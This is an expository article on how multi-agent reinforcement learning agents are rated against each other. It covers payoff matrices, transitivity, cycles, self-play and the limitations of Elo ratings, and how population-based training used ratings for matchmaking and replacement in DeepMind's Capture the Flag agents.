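# Population-based training and the limits of Elo ratings in multi-agent reinforcement learning

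## Agents that can only be measured against each other

Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies learning programs that share one environment, often as opponents in a game. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It observes a situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the program to increase the total reward it can expect. The result is a policy, a rule (usually a neural network) that turns observations into actions. An agent is one such policy, fixed once its training ends, and a population is a set of agents trained or evaluated together.

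In a maze task, the reward is also a test score, so two agents can be compared by their scores. Competitive games have no such fixed test. A chess program that wins 90% of its games may be playing at master level against club players or at club level against beginners. Garrido-Merchán (2026) says in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that the average reward against the training opponents measures a pair of policies rather than either one. Human experts used to provide an independent standard, but Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) point out in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that agents trained far beyond human performance can really only be tested on each other.

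### The payoff matrix

The data are therefore match results. Every agent plays every other agent many times, and p(i, j) is the share of games that agent i wins against agent j. The table of these numbers is called the payoff matrix. Balduzzi and colleagues give a real example for three Go programs: a version of DeepMind's AlphaGo that uses a value network (which estimates who is winning), another that uses a policy network (which proposes moves), and the older program Zen. Each entry is the win rate of the row program against the column program.

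| | AlphaGo, value | AlphaGo, policy | Zen |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, value | – | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| AlphaGo, policy | 0.3 | – | 1.0 |
| Zen | 0.6 | 0.0 | – |

Half of this table is redundant. Leaving draws aside, p(i, j) + p(j, i) = 1, so the entries below the diagonal follow from those above it. Log-odds turn the redundancy into a neat symmetry. Define

L(i, j) = log( p(i, j) / (1 − p(i, j)) ).

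Since 1 − p(i, j) = p(j, i), swapping the players inverts the fraction, so L(j, i) = −L(i, j). A matrix with this property is antisymmetric. An even match has log-odds of 0, a win rate of 0.7 has log-odds of about 0.85, and a win rate of 0.3 has log-odds of about −0.85. A win rate of 1.0, like the policy version's against Zen, has infinite log-odds and needs special treatment.

A payoff matrix covers only agents that have already been trained. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, therefore start from a "functional-form game". This is a function φ(v, w) that takes any two agents, each described by its network weights, for example, and returns a score that is positive if v wins, negative if v loses and zero for a tie. The function is antisymmetric, so φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v). It reduces a whole game of Go to one number for each pair of agents.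 Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, likewise treat each trained network as a single strategy in an "empirical game".

For a fixed opponent w, φ(·, w) is an ordinary objective that a learning algorithm can maximise, but the objective changes with the opponent, which is why the agents have no fixed test. A payoff matrix can also mislead, because it is only a finite sample of φ. In a population of only rock and paper players, for example, paper looks like the better agent until someone trains a scissors player.

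### Transitive, additive, cyclic

A payoff matrix is transitive if, whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A also usually beats C. "Usually" here means more than half the time, by any margin. If every pair has a favourite, a transitive population has a ranking from best to worst in which each agent is the favourite against every agent below it.

Additivity, which Elo ratings assume, is a stronger property. It requires a rating r(i) for each agent such that every log-odds entry is a difference of ratings, L(i, j) = r(i) − r(j). Log-odds then add along a chain of agents, and odds multiply. If A beats B 60% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 2, and B beats C 60% of the time, then A must beat C with odds of 9 to 4, or 69% of the time.

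Strang, Abbott and Thomas (2020), in *The Network HHD*, give an equivalent condition, which is that the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of agents. For three agents, this means that "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" must be exactly as likely as the same three matches with all the results reversed. They call this condition "arbitrage-free", a term from currency trading, because nobody can then expect to profit by betting around a loop.

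Every additive matrix is transitive, because ratings are numbers, which have an order. But a transitive matrix need not be additive. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) gives a three-player example in which player 1 beats each of the others with probability γ, and player 2 beats player 3 with probability δ. If γ = 0.55 and δ = 0.95, the players rank in the order 1, 2, 3, but additivity would require player 1 to beat player 3 about 96% of the time instead of 55%.

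A cycle is a chain of agents in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. The Go programs form a cycle because the value version beats the policy version, the policy version beats Zen, and Zen beats the value version. No ranking predicts all three results correctly. Cycles can be much longer, but if every pair has a favourite, each long cycle contains a cycle of three. Suppose a long cycle begins A, B, C. If C is the favourite against A, these three agents already form a cycle. If A is the favourite, removing B leaves a shorter cycle, and the same step can be repeated until a cycle of three is found. Counting cycles of three is therefore enough to detect whether there are any cycles, but not to determine how long they are.

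Some apparent cycles are only noise. The entries of a payoff matrix are estimates, and they can easily show the wrong winner when two agents are nearly even. *ShuttleArena* (2026), a study of agents playing simulated badminton, uses 200 rallies per entry, which leaves an uncertainty of about ±7 percentage points when the win rate is near 50%. Strang and colleagues warn that uncertainty in the data is easily confused with real intransitivity.

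The literature uses "transitive" for different properties. Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) call a game transitive only when its payoffs are rating differences, while Bertrand and colleagues require only that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Statisticians call the stronger property "linear stochastic transitivity". Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, say that work on paired comparisons almost universally assumes this property and rarely checks it, although violations are common.

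| Source | Name for order alone | Name for rating differences |
|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and colleagues | transitive | additive |
| Strang and colleagues | transitive | perfectly transitive, arbitrage-free |
| Czarnecki and colleagues | monotonic | – |
| Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019 | – | transitive |
| Singh and Davidov | – | linear stochastic transitivity |

"Monotonic" is the most confusing of these terms. Czarnecki and colleagues use it to mean only that the players can be ordered by who beats whom. Balduzzi and colleagues use it for a stronger condition, that the payoff is an increasing function of the difference in ratings. The three-player example above meets the first condition but not the second. Player 2 does better against player 3 than player 1 does, so under any increasing function player 2 would need a higher rating than player 1, but player 1 wins their match.

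### Best responses and equilibria

Rock-paper-scissors is the smallest game with a cycle. Scoring a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, its payoff matrix is:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Every row sums to zero, so each move loses as much as it wins, and no move is best overall. A move can still be a best response, which is the strategy that earns the highest payoff against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. The best response to rock is paper. Against an opponent who plays rock half the time and paper half the time, rock averages −0.5, scissors 0 and paper 0.5, so the best response is again paper.

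A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others. In a symmetric zero-sum game, where both sides have the same options and one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy is a mixture that no opponent beats on average. In rock-paper-scissors, the only such mixture is one third of each move. If an opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, then rock earns s − p on average against that opponent, paper earns r − s and scissors earns p − r. These three payoffs sum to zero, so unless all of them are zero, which means r = p = s, at least one is positive, and the move that earns it beats the mixture.

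Balduzzi and colleagues describe the equilibrium as, loosely, a replacement for the best agent in games that have none. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is a cautious strategy that mixes the three moves evenly. It never loses on average, but it also only ties on average with an opponent who always plays rock, whom paper would beat every round.

### Self-play

The simplest opponent for an agent to train against is itself. In self-play, the agent plays a copy of its current version until it finds a version that beats the copy. That version becomes the new opponent, and the process repeats.

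Self-play has an advantage over training against a fixed opponent because it keeps the match close to even at every stage. Suppose win probabilities follow a logistic curve in the rating difference, as Elo's model assumes. The slope of that curve is p(1 − p), where p is the learner's probability of winning, and it measures how much a small improvement would raise that probability. The slope is 0.25 in an even match but about 0.01, some 25 times smaller, against an opponent the learner already beats 99% of the time, which leaves almost nothing to learn from. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the result of self-play as a natural curriculum and credits the method with a key part in superhuman play at chess and Go.

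Whether the curriculum produces stronger agents overall depends on transitivity. Self-play tests only whether version 10 beats version 9. In a transitive game that is enough, because version 9 beat version 8, which beat version 7, and so on, so version 10 beats them all. This argument doesn't require additivity, but without additivity, a new version can win less often against an older opponent than its predecessor did. If self-play moves through the three-player example from player 3 to player 2 to player 1, each new player beats the one before, but the last step lowers the win rate against player 3 from 95% to 55%. *DiffFP* (2025), a paper on learning to compete in continuous-control tasks, notes that progress can stall even in transitive games, because training gets stuck in a local optimum or the network cannot represent a better strategy.

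In a game with cycles, an agent can beat its previous version without improving overall. In rock-paper-scissors, self-play that starts with an agent that always plays rock will find paper, then scissors, then rock again. After three rounds of training, the agent is back where it began, despite a perfect win rate against its predecessor in every round. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) likewise reports that basic self-play is effective in transitive games but can fall into cyclic learning in others.

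Learners that change gradually have the same problem. Garrido-Merchán ran two players against each other at rock-paper-scissors, each mixing the three moves and shifting its probabilities towards whatever had worked so far. Both started near the equilibrium, the first with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Over 2,000 steps, their combined distance from the equilibrium (the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much probability distributions differ) grew from 0.036 to 1.202. The first player's probability of rock fell to 0.138. The win rate would have looked flat, since the two players were rotating together. Their average play over the whole run does converge to the equilibrium, so in a game like this the latest version can be a poor choice to keep.

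Larger games show milder forms of the same problem. In *ShuttleArena*, later versions usually beat earlier ones, but a version that does well against recent opponents can still be vulnerable to an older style. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) used language models to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs fight for control of a simulated computer. Programs that were evolved against only the latest opponent formed many rock-paper-scissors triples. Increasing the number of past opponents from one to ten cut the number of triples by 77%.

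KataGo is a superhuman Go program that learned by self-play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an agent solely to beat it, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The agent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, mainly by luring it into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones. Yet the agent loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo would easily beat, so the three form a cycle. This cycle has been hard to remove. KataGo's developer added positions from such attacks to the training data, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched heavily before each move.

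Anyone who trains agents for competitive games must therefore decide how to rank them when results may contain cycles, and which opponents to train them against when each opponent sets a different objective. Many training systems, including some that keep whole populations of agents, use the Elo rating, a single number per agent, for both decisions.

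## How Elo works and three ways it goes wrong

Arpad Elo designed his rating system for chess, where most players never meet. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of a match between them. After the match, both ratings change, and they change more when the result is more surprising. The governing bodies of international chess and football use versions of this system. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) lists two main applications in machine learning: measuring game-playing agents and ranking language models on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena.

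### The formula and the update

Write R(i) for the rating of agent i. The predicted probability that i beats j is

q(i, j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R(i) − R(j)) / 400)).

Equal ratings give a prediction of 50%. A lead of 200 points gives about 76%, as calculated in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), a study of classical chess. A lead of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1, or 91%. The constants 10 and 400 are conventions that set the size of a point. One unit of natural log-odds equals about 174 points.

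Statisticians call Elo's formula the Bradley-Terry model. Each player has a fixed strength, and the probability of a win is the logistic function of the difference in strengths. Every predicted log-odds is therefore a difference of two ratings, so the formula can only describe a population whose log-odds are additive in this way. Elo himself used a normal curve instead of the logistic one, but the two have similar shapes and the choice matters little in practice.

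Because the formula uses only rating differences, adding 100 points to every rating changes no prediction. For the same reason, if every player in a training population improves by the same amount, the average rating stays flat, however rapid the progress. One remedy is to include an opponent of known strength. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained agents to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones set the rating of MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, to zero, so every other rating measured the distance from perfect play. On the steep part of the learning curve, a tenfold increase in training computation raised ratings by about 500 points.

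After a match between i and j, let S be 1 if i won and 0 if i lost. The update is

R(i) ← R(i) + K · (S − q(i, j))

R(j) ← R(j) − K · (S − q(i, j)),

where K is a constant, often 16 or 32. Suppose A has 1600 points, B has 1400 and K is 32. The formula predicts a score of 0.76 for A. If A wins, A gains 32 × 0.24 = 7.7 points and B loses the same number. If B wins, B gains 32 × 0.76 = 24.3 points at A's expense. An upset moves the ratings about three times as far as the expected result, and the total number of points never changes.

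A larger K lets ratings follow changes in agents' skill but makes the ratings noisier. With a small K or few matches, ratings may never get close to the values they would converge to. Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, examined six years of FIFA's ranking of men's national football teams and found that the vast majority of teams' ratings had not converged.

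The update looks like a rule of thumb, but it is also a step of gradient descent, the standard method for fitting models in machine learning. Measure the error of a prediction by its log loss,

−S · log q − (1 − S) · log(1 − q),

which is small when the model gave the actual result a high probability. The derivative of this loss with respect to q is (q − S) / (q(1 − q)). With ratings in log-odds units, the derivative of q with respect to i's rating is q(1 − q). The two factors of q(1 − q) cancel, so the slope of the loss is simply q − S, and a small step downhill adds a multiple of S − q to i's rating. That is the Elo update. Szczecinski proves that the cancellation happens only for the logistic curve, so with Elo's original normal curve the match is approximate.

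This reading provides a guarantee that holds even if the Bradley-Terry model is false. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) applies a standard theorem about online gradient descent to show that, if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, Elo's average loss approaches that of the best fixed ratings chosen in hindsight. The gap shrinks in proportion to √(N/T), for N players and T games. The theorem does not guarantee that the best fixed ratings are good, and in a game with strong cycles they can be useless.

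### Where the ratings settle

Suppose every agent plays every other agent equally often, and the matches go on for a long time. The ratings stop drifting when the average update is zero for every agent. As Balduzzi and colleagues show, this happens exactly when

sum over j of p(i, j) = sum over j of q(i, j), for every agent i.

The left side is the number of wins agent i gets in one round of matches, and the right side is the number its rating predicts. Elo has to predict each agent's total correctly, but its predictions for individual matches can all be wrong. For example, an agent that wins 90% of its games against B and 10% against C has the same total as an agent that wins 50% against each.

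Very different payoff matrices can therefore produce identical ratings. A population of 100 agents has 4,950 separate win rates, but its ratings contain only 99 independent differences. For any three agents A, B and C, raising A's win rate against B, B's against C, and C's against A by 10 percentage points each leaves every agent's total win rate unchanged. No rating changes, although this moves the three agents toward a cycle or strengthens an existing one.

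In a balanced round robin, the win totals also determine the order of the Elo ratings. Tang and colleagues prove that when opponents are drawn uniformly at random, the fitted Elo ranking is the same as the ranking by average win rate. The proof adds an imaginary match of each agent against itself, which contributes half a win to both sides of the equation. The right side is then f(R(i)), where f(x) is the total score that the formula predicts for an agent rated x against the whole population. Since f is the same for every agent and rises with x, an agent with more wins has a higher rating.

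For Elo to predict each match correctly, and not just each total, the population must be additive. By the condition of Strang and colleagues, the log-odds must then sum to zero around every loop, and it is enough to check the triples:

L(i, j) + L(j, k) + L(k, i) = 0, for all i, j and k.

Triples are enough because we can choose any agent k as a reference and set r(i) = L(i, k). Since L(k, i) = −L(i, k), the condition rearranges to L(i, j) = L(i, k) − L(j, k) = r(i) − r(j), which is additivity. When the condition holds, an agent's rating in log-odds units is its average log-odds against the population, up to a constant shared by all agents.

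### Cycles

Rock, paper and scissors each win one of their two matches, so they get equal ratings. Elo therefore predicts a 50% chance of winning for every match, although the true probabilities are all 0 or 100%. Three copies of the same agent would receive the same ratings.

Updating the ratings after each match doesn't help, because the leader is then just the latest winner. If rock, paper and scissors all start at zero with K = 32 and paper beats rock, paper leads with 16 points. When scissors then beats paper, scissors leads with 17 and paper falls back to near zero. When rock then beats scissors, rock takes the lead, but all three are within two points of where they began.

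Most real cycles are less symmetrical, and in those the ratings can be misleading as well as uninformative. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo to eight Go programs. Three of them, Zen and the two AlphaGo versions, beat one another in a cycle.

| Match | Actual win rate | Elo prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, value against AlphaGo, policy | 70% | 41% |
| AlphaGo, policy against Zen | 100% | 67% |
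| Zen against AlphaGo, value | 60% | 42% |

Elo's ranking names the wrong favourite in two of the three matches, although other rankings would be wrong in only one.

All of this assumes a balanced schedule. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, study what happens under other schedules when the model's assumptions fail. One result is that cycles in the game do not by themselves make the ratings drift indefinitely. Suppose the win rates and the frequency of each pairing are fixed, no win rate is exactly 0 or 1, and a chain of matches links every agent to every other. Then there is exactly one set of ratings at which the expected change is zero. It is also the maximum-likelihood fit, the set that makes the observed results most probable.

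The ratings Elo settles on depend on the schedule of who plays whom. Whenever the log-odds are not additive, at least two schedules lead to different final ratings. The proof uses schedules with so few pairings that they contain no loops. Without loops, the ratings can fit every scheduled match exactly, and the rating difference between any two agents is the sum of the log-odds along the one path that connects them. If two paths between the same agents have different sums, the schedules containing those paths give different ratings.

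For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75% of the time. If only A–B and B–C matches are played, A's rating settles 191 points above B's, and B's settles 191 points above C's. These ratings imply that A has a 90% chance of beating C, when the true chance is 25%. The choice of matches also determines who ranks first. Leaving out only the A–B matches puts B on top, and leaving out only the B–C matches puts C on top.

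Hamilton and colleagues call the set of final ratings that different schedules can produce the "Elotope" of a game. The Elotope is a single point if the game is additive and spreads out as the game becomes less additive. They use this idea to motivate a measure of intransitivity, but calculating it requires a win rate for every pair of agents. In their simulations, a precise estimate took more than 1,000 matches per pair, and anyone with that much data has less need for Elo.

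### Copies

A balanced round robin removes scheduling bias, but the evaluator must still choose which agents to include. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this problem with another cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with log-odds of 4.6, or about 99% of the time. The three agents are in identical positions, so each one's average log-odds is zero. The table shows each agent's log-odds against every other, and the average of its row, after a second copy of C is added.

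| | A | B | C | Copy of C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4.6 | −4.6 | −4.6 | −1.15 |
| B | −4.6 | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 1.15 |
| C | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of C | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B now looks like the best agent and A like the worst, although no agent has changed. The extra copy of C raises B's rating because B beats C, and it lowers A's rating because A loses to C.

The averages in the table differ from Elo ratings because the two match only in additive populations. Solving the stationary condition for these four agents puts B about 90 points above the two Cs and A about 90 points below them, rather than the 200 points each way that the averages would correspond to. Elo therefore gives B a 74% chance of beating A, although B wins only one in a hundred of their games. With ten Cs, the gaps between B and the Cs and between the Cs and A each grow to about 370 points,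 and they approach 800 as more copies of C are added.

Copies would do no harm in an additive population, because one set of ratings fits every match exactly, no matter how many are against C. In other populations, adding a copy of C has much the same effect as scheduling more matches against C, so this is the schedule problem again, but harder to notice.

Duplicates are also hard to avoid with neural networks. Saved versions from one training run may play almost identically, and two networks with different weights can have the same strengths and weaknesses. The ratings therefore depend on which networks someone decides to count as separate agents. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that this can mislead population-based training, which periodically replaces weak agents with copies of strong ones. They propose a rating based on Nash equilibria that does not change when copies are added.

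### A clear order that Elo reverses

Elo can also fail without cycles, even when every pair has a favourite and the favourites form a perfect ranking. In a three-player example from Bertrand and colleagues, player 1 beats each of the other two with probability γ = 0.55, and player 2 beats player 3 with probability δ = 0.95. The log-odds around the triple sum to 2.94 instead of zero, so no set of ratings can fit all three matches.

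In one round of matches, the expected number of wins is 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 for player 1, 0.45 + 0.95 = 1.40 for player 2 and 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50 for player 3. The ratings that reproduce these totals put player 2 about 77 points above player 1 and about 231 points above player 3.

| Match | Actual win rate | Elo prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 against player 2 | 55% | 39% |
| Player 1 against player 3 | 55% | 71% |
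| Player 2 against player 3 | 95% | 79% |

Although every total is right, every prediction is off by 16 percentage points, which is enough to make the wrong player the favourite in the match between the top two.

Bertrand and colleagues mapped the reversal by fitting Elo for many values of γ and δ. For a balanced round robin, the exact boundary follows from the rule that the Elo order is the order of win totals. Player 2 ends up above player 1 when

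(1 − γ) + δ > 2γ, which simplifies to δ > 3γ − 1.

For γ = 0.55, any δ above 0.65 causes a reversal. Since δ cannot exceed 1, a reversal requires γ to be below two thirds, so with three players it only affects fairly close matches.

Larger populations lose that protection. Suppose player 1 beats each of its nine opponents 80% of the time, for 7.2 expected wins in nine games. Player 2 beats player 1 only 20% of the time but beats each of the other eight with probability δ, for 0.2 + 8δ expected wins. If δ is above 0.875, player 2 gets the higher rating despite usually losing to player 1, because it beats the eight weaker players more often than player 1 does.

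Whether this counts as an error depends on what the rating is for. In the three-player example, player 2 wins 70% of its games and player 1 wins 55%, so player 2 is the better choice if the goal is the highest average score against this population, while player 1 is the better choice if the goal is an agent that beats all the others. The average score also depends on which players are included. Without player 3, player 1 would have the higher rating.

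The failure comes from unequal margins. The margin of a match is the favourite's win rate minus the underdog's, so a 55% win rate gives a margin of 0.10 and a 95% win rate gives 0.90. A reversal occurs when player 2's margin over player 3 is more than three times player 1's margin. Vadori and Savani (2023) prove more generally, in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, that Elo preserves the order of a transitive population of n agents without ties if all margins are small and the ratio of the largest to the smallest stays below a limit slightly under n/(n − 2). That limit is about 3 for three agents, 1.25 for ten and 1.02 for a hundred, so few large populations will satisfy this condition.

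They also propose a fix, which is to pass every margin through a curve that compresses large values much more than small ones, fit Elo, and then reverse the transformation. With enough compression, the order is always correct, because nearly all wins count the same and the ranking approaches a count of opponents beaten. However, a 51% result then counts almost as much as a 95% result, and the favourite in a 51% match may well appear stronger only because of sampling error.

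In *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) had already given examples of transitive data that Bradley-Terry models fit poorly. They assume a stronger kind of order, in which a higher-ranked agent does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent. The three-player example violates this assumption. When the stronger order does hold, higher-ranked agents have higher win totals, and Elo ranks them correctly in a balanced round robin even if its probabilities are wrong.

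With an unbalanced schedule, Elo can misrank even players who satisfy the stronger property. Tang and colleagues construct five such players, with player 1 the best and player 5 the worst. Only four pairings take place: 1–2, 2–4, 4–5 and 3–5. Player 3 plays only player 5 and wins 99% of the time. Player 2 beats player 4 only 70% of the time, and player 4 is barely better than player 5. Elo rates player 3 about 640 points above player 2, which implies that player 3 would win 98% of their games, but player 2 would actually win 60%. Tang and colleagues also simulated 10,000 games and calculated error bars for the ratings. The ranges for players 2 and 3 were far apart, so they did not reveal the mistake, because error bars measure sampling noise and the mistake comes from the model.

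Real schedules are rarely balanced. In seven of the eight real datasets that Tang and colleagues studied, higher-rated players tended to meet higher-rated opponents. Many game platforms arrange this because evenly matched games are more interesting to play.

### Why Elo is still in use

Despite these problems, no other rating system has replaced Elo. Szczecinski credits its simplicity, its transparent logic and its ability to track changes in players' skill. Elo stores one number per agent, and an update takes a few arithmetic operations.

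Elo's main advantage is that it needs little data. In 2014 the chess site Lichess recorded 11.6 million standard games among about 185,000 players. Those players form 17 billion pairs, so nearly all of the payoff matrix is empty, and methods that need the full matrix can't be used. Unlike methods that estimate each pair separately, Elo can predict a match between two players who have never met, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them.

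*Matrix concentration inequalities for time-inhomogeneous Markov chains* (2026) describes an earlier proof by Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti that, if the Bradley-Terry model is correct and skills are fixed, Elo approaches the true ratings about as efficiently as the best known estimators. The paper also gives conditions under which Elo tracks skills that change.

For real games the model is usually false. Tang and colleagues tested it on results from chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft, Hearthstone, the board game Renju and Chatbot Arena, and rejected it in all eight cases. They also compared how well different systems predicted the next result. In all but Hearthstone, the lowest loss came from Elo or one of two close relatives, Glicko and TrueSkill, which add a measure of uncertainty to each player's single rating. For tennis, Elo's loss was 0.624. A system that tracked a separate win rate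 for each pair of players had a loss of 0.682, only slightly better than the 0.693 from guessing 50% every time.

A wrong model can predict better in this comparison because prediction error has two sources. One is the mismatch between the model and the game, which more data doesn't remove. The other is error in estimating the model's parameters, which is large when there are many parameters and few games. Elo has a large error of the first type and a small one of the second. In the data that Tang and colleagues examined, estimation error was typically the larger of the two below roughly 1,000 games per player.

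*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for ranking agents across many tasks when every measurement costs money, counting the agent with the higher score on a task as the winner of a match. Elo reliably reduced the ranking error on both synthetic data and results from Atari games, although a method based on voting theory did significantly better on the Atari data. The synthetic data came from a single true ranking with added noise, so this part of the test provides little evidence about populations whose true relations are cyclic.

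Elo's predictions get worse the further a game is from additive. Bertrand and colleagues hid a fifth of the entries in several artificial payoff matrices and used Elo to predict them. The predictions were almost perfect in a purely additive game. The typical error rose to about 10 percentage points when they mixed in a cyclic game with a weight of one quarter, and to about 28 points in the purely cyclic game.

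Scarce data is a weaker argument for Elo with artificial agents than with people, since programs can play as many matches as the hardware allows. Jones had 2,800 saved agents and played 1,024 games for each pairing, about 700 million in total. With that much data, the extra difficulty of learning a richer model almost disappears. Tang and colleagues simulated millions of games from the payoff matrix of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, whose 888 agents each played thousands of times. In those games, a system with several numbers per agent predicted results better than Elo.

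## How population-based training uses ratings to match and replace agents

Some systems use Elo ratings during training to decide which agents play each other and which to replace. The systems in this section use population-based training (PBT), which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) originally designed, in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, to choose hyperparameters. These are the settings of a learning algorithm, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update to a network's weights. Bad settings can ruin a training run, and the best values often change during training.

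### The original loop

PBT trains many networks in parallel. Each member of the population has its own weights, its own settings and a current score, and repeats the same loop:

1. Train for a while with the current settings.
2. Measure the score on the task that matters.
3. Go back to step 1 unless enough training has passed since the last change. In the reinforcement learning experiments, this took between 1 and 10 million of the agent's actions.
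4. Compare the score with those of other members. If it is low, copy the weights and settings of a better member.
5. After copying, perturb the settings, for example by multiplying each one by 0.8 or 1.2, and carry on training from the copied weights.

Designers choose when a member's score is low enough for it to copy another member. Under one rule, a member in the bottom 20% copies a random member of the top 20%. Under another, a member compares itself with one random member and copies it if that member's last ten scores are significantly higher. When training ends, the member with the highest score is the result.

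A small example in the paper shows why copying helps. The aim is to maximise 1.2 − (x² + y²), which has a maximum of 1.2, but the learning algorithm can only follow the slope of 1.2 − (a·x² + b·y²), where a and b are settings. Two workers start at x = y = 0.9, one with a = 1 and b = 0, the other with a = 0 and b = 1. On its own, each worker brings one coordinate to zero, leaves the other at 0.9 and ends with a score of about 0.4. If the weaker worker copies the better one every four steps and perturbs its settings, the pair reaches the optimum. Most of the gain comes from the copying, which lets one worker build on the other's progress.

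Jaderberg and colleagues (2017) compared PBT with random search, which trains the same number of networks but never copies between them. PBT raised the best agent's score from 93% to 106% of human performance on a set of 3D navigation and shooting tasks, from 147% to 181% on four Atari games, and from 36% to 39% on small StarCraft II tasks. Copying only the weights or tuning only the settings worked less well than doing both.

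The method is greedy because it keeps whatever scores best now. Populations of ten or fewer gave erratic and sometimes poor results, while 20 to 40 members were enough for consistent gains. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) argues that greedy selection can also hurt late in training, making PBT perform worse than a good hand-tuned schedule.

In all these experiments the score came from a fixed task, so replacing one agent did not affect any other agent's score, and an agent that copied a higher scorer improved, apart from noise. Neither is guaranteed when the score comes from matches within the population.

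### Capture the Flag

The best-known system of this kind plays Capture the Flag, a team mode of the first-person shooter Quake III Arena. Each team tries to carry the other team's flag back to its own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Players can tag opponents to send them back to their starting point. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained 30 agents together in two-against-two games on randomly generated maps, for about 450,000 games. The agents received only the screen pixels and the game's points.

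A game involves 4,500 actions per player and produces one result. An agent that trained on the result alone learned nothing. Each agent therefore had its own internal reward, a table with a value for each of 13 events, such as picking up a flag or being tagged while carrying one. This created two objectives:

J_inner = expected sum over time of γ^t · w(ρ_t)

J_outer = probability that the agent's team wins

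Here ρ_t is the game event at time t, w(ρ_t) is the agent's own reward for it, and γ = 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network's weights to increase J_inner. PBT adjusts the reward table and the other settings to increase J_outer. Both objectives are averages over the maps, teammates and opponents that the agent meets, so both change when the population changes.

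Elo ratings connect these two levels. The system adds up the ratings of each team's members and puts the difference between the two teams' totals into the usual Elo formula. Unlike ordinary Elo, this also assumes that an agent contributes the same amount to any team, so the ratings cannot represent two agents working unusually well together.

The ratings first determine who plays. For each game, the system picks one agent at random and then three others, giving each candidate a weight of

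exp( −(P − 0.5)² / (2σ²) ), with σ = 1/6,

where P is the predicted probability that the first agent beats the candidate. This is a normal curve centred on an even match. The weight is 1 when P is 0.5, about 0.6 when P is two thirds and 0.06 when P is 0.9. Much stronger and much weaker agents are equally unlikely to be chosen. The purpose is to keep results uncertain enough to learn from while still providing some variety. The four players are then split into teams at random, so an agent's teammates also tend to have similar ratings.

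The ratings also determine which agents copy which. Periodically, the system compares each agent with another chosen at random and predicts the result of a match between two copies of the first and two copies of the second. The published rule is ambiguous. The "losing agent" copies the better one when an agent's estimated win probability is "less than 70%". Taken literally, this threshold would make an agent copy an equal, or even an agent it usually beats. More plausibly, the weaker agent copies when the stronger one has at least a 70% chance of winning. Because each team contains two copies, the rating gap between teams is twice the gap between agents, so a 70% chance corresponds to a gap of about 74 points between the agents.

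The predicted match never takes place during training, because the four players in a training game are always different members of the population. The decision to replace an agent therefore depends entirely on the assumption that a team's rating is the sum of its players' ratings and that the difference between two teams' ratings predicts the result.

After copying, each inherited setting has a 5% chance of changing by 20% up or down, so most stay the same. The agent then plays 1,000 games before its settings can change again. Early in the run, agents gave themselves a large reward for picking up the opposing flag. Selection later shrank this reward and doubled both the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for a capture by the opposing team.

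### How strong the agents were

To test the agents outside their own population, Jaderberg and colleagues (2018) ran tournaments with 40 people with experience of first-person games. Teams mixed humans and agents at random, on maps that neither had seen before. Pairs of humans captured an average of 16 fewer flags per game than pairs of agents. Humans beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and then only 5% of the time.

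This advantage came partly from accuracy and reaction speed. The agents hit 80% of their tags, compared with 48% for humans, and reacted to a new opponent in about 258 milliseconds, compared with 559. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), DeepMind's account of the version published in *Science*, describes other agents trained with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds. Strong human players won only 21% of their games against these agents.

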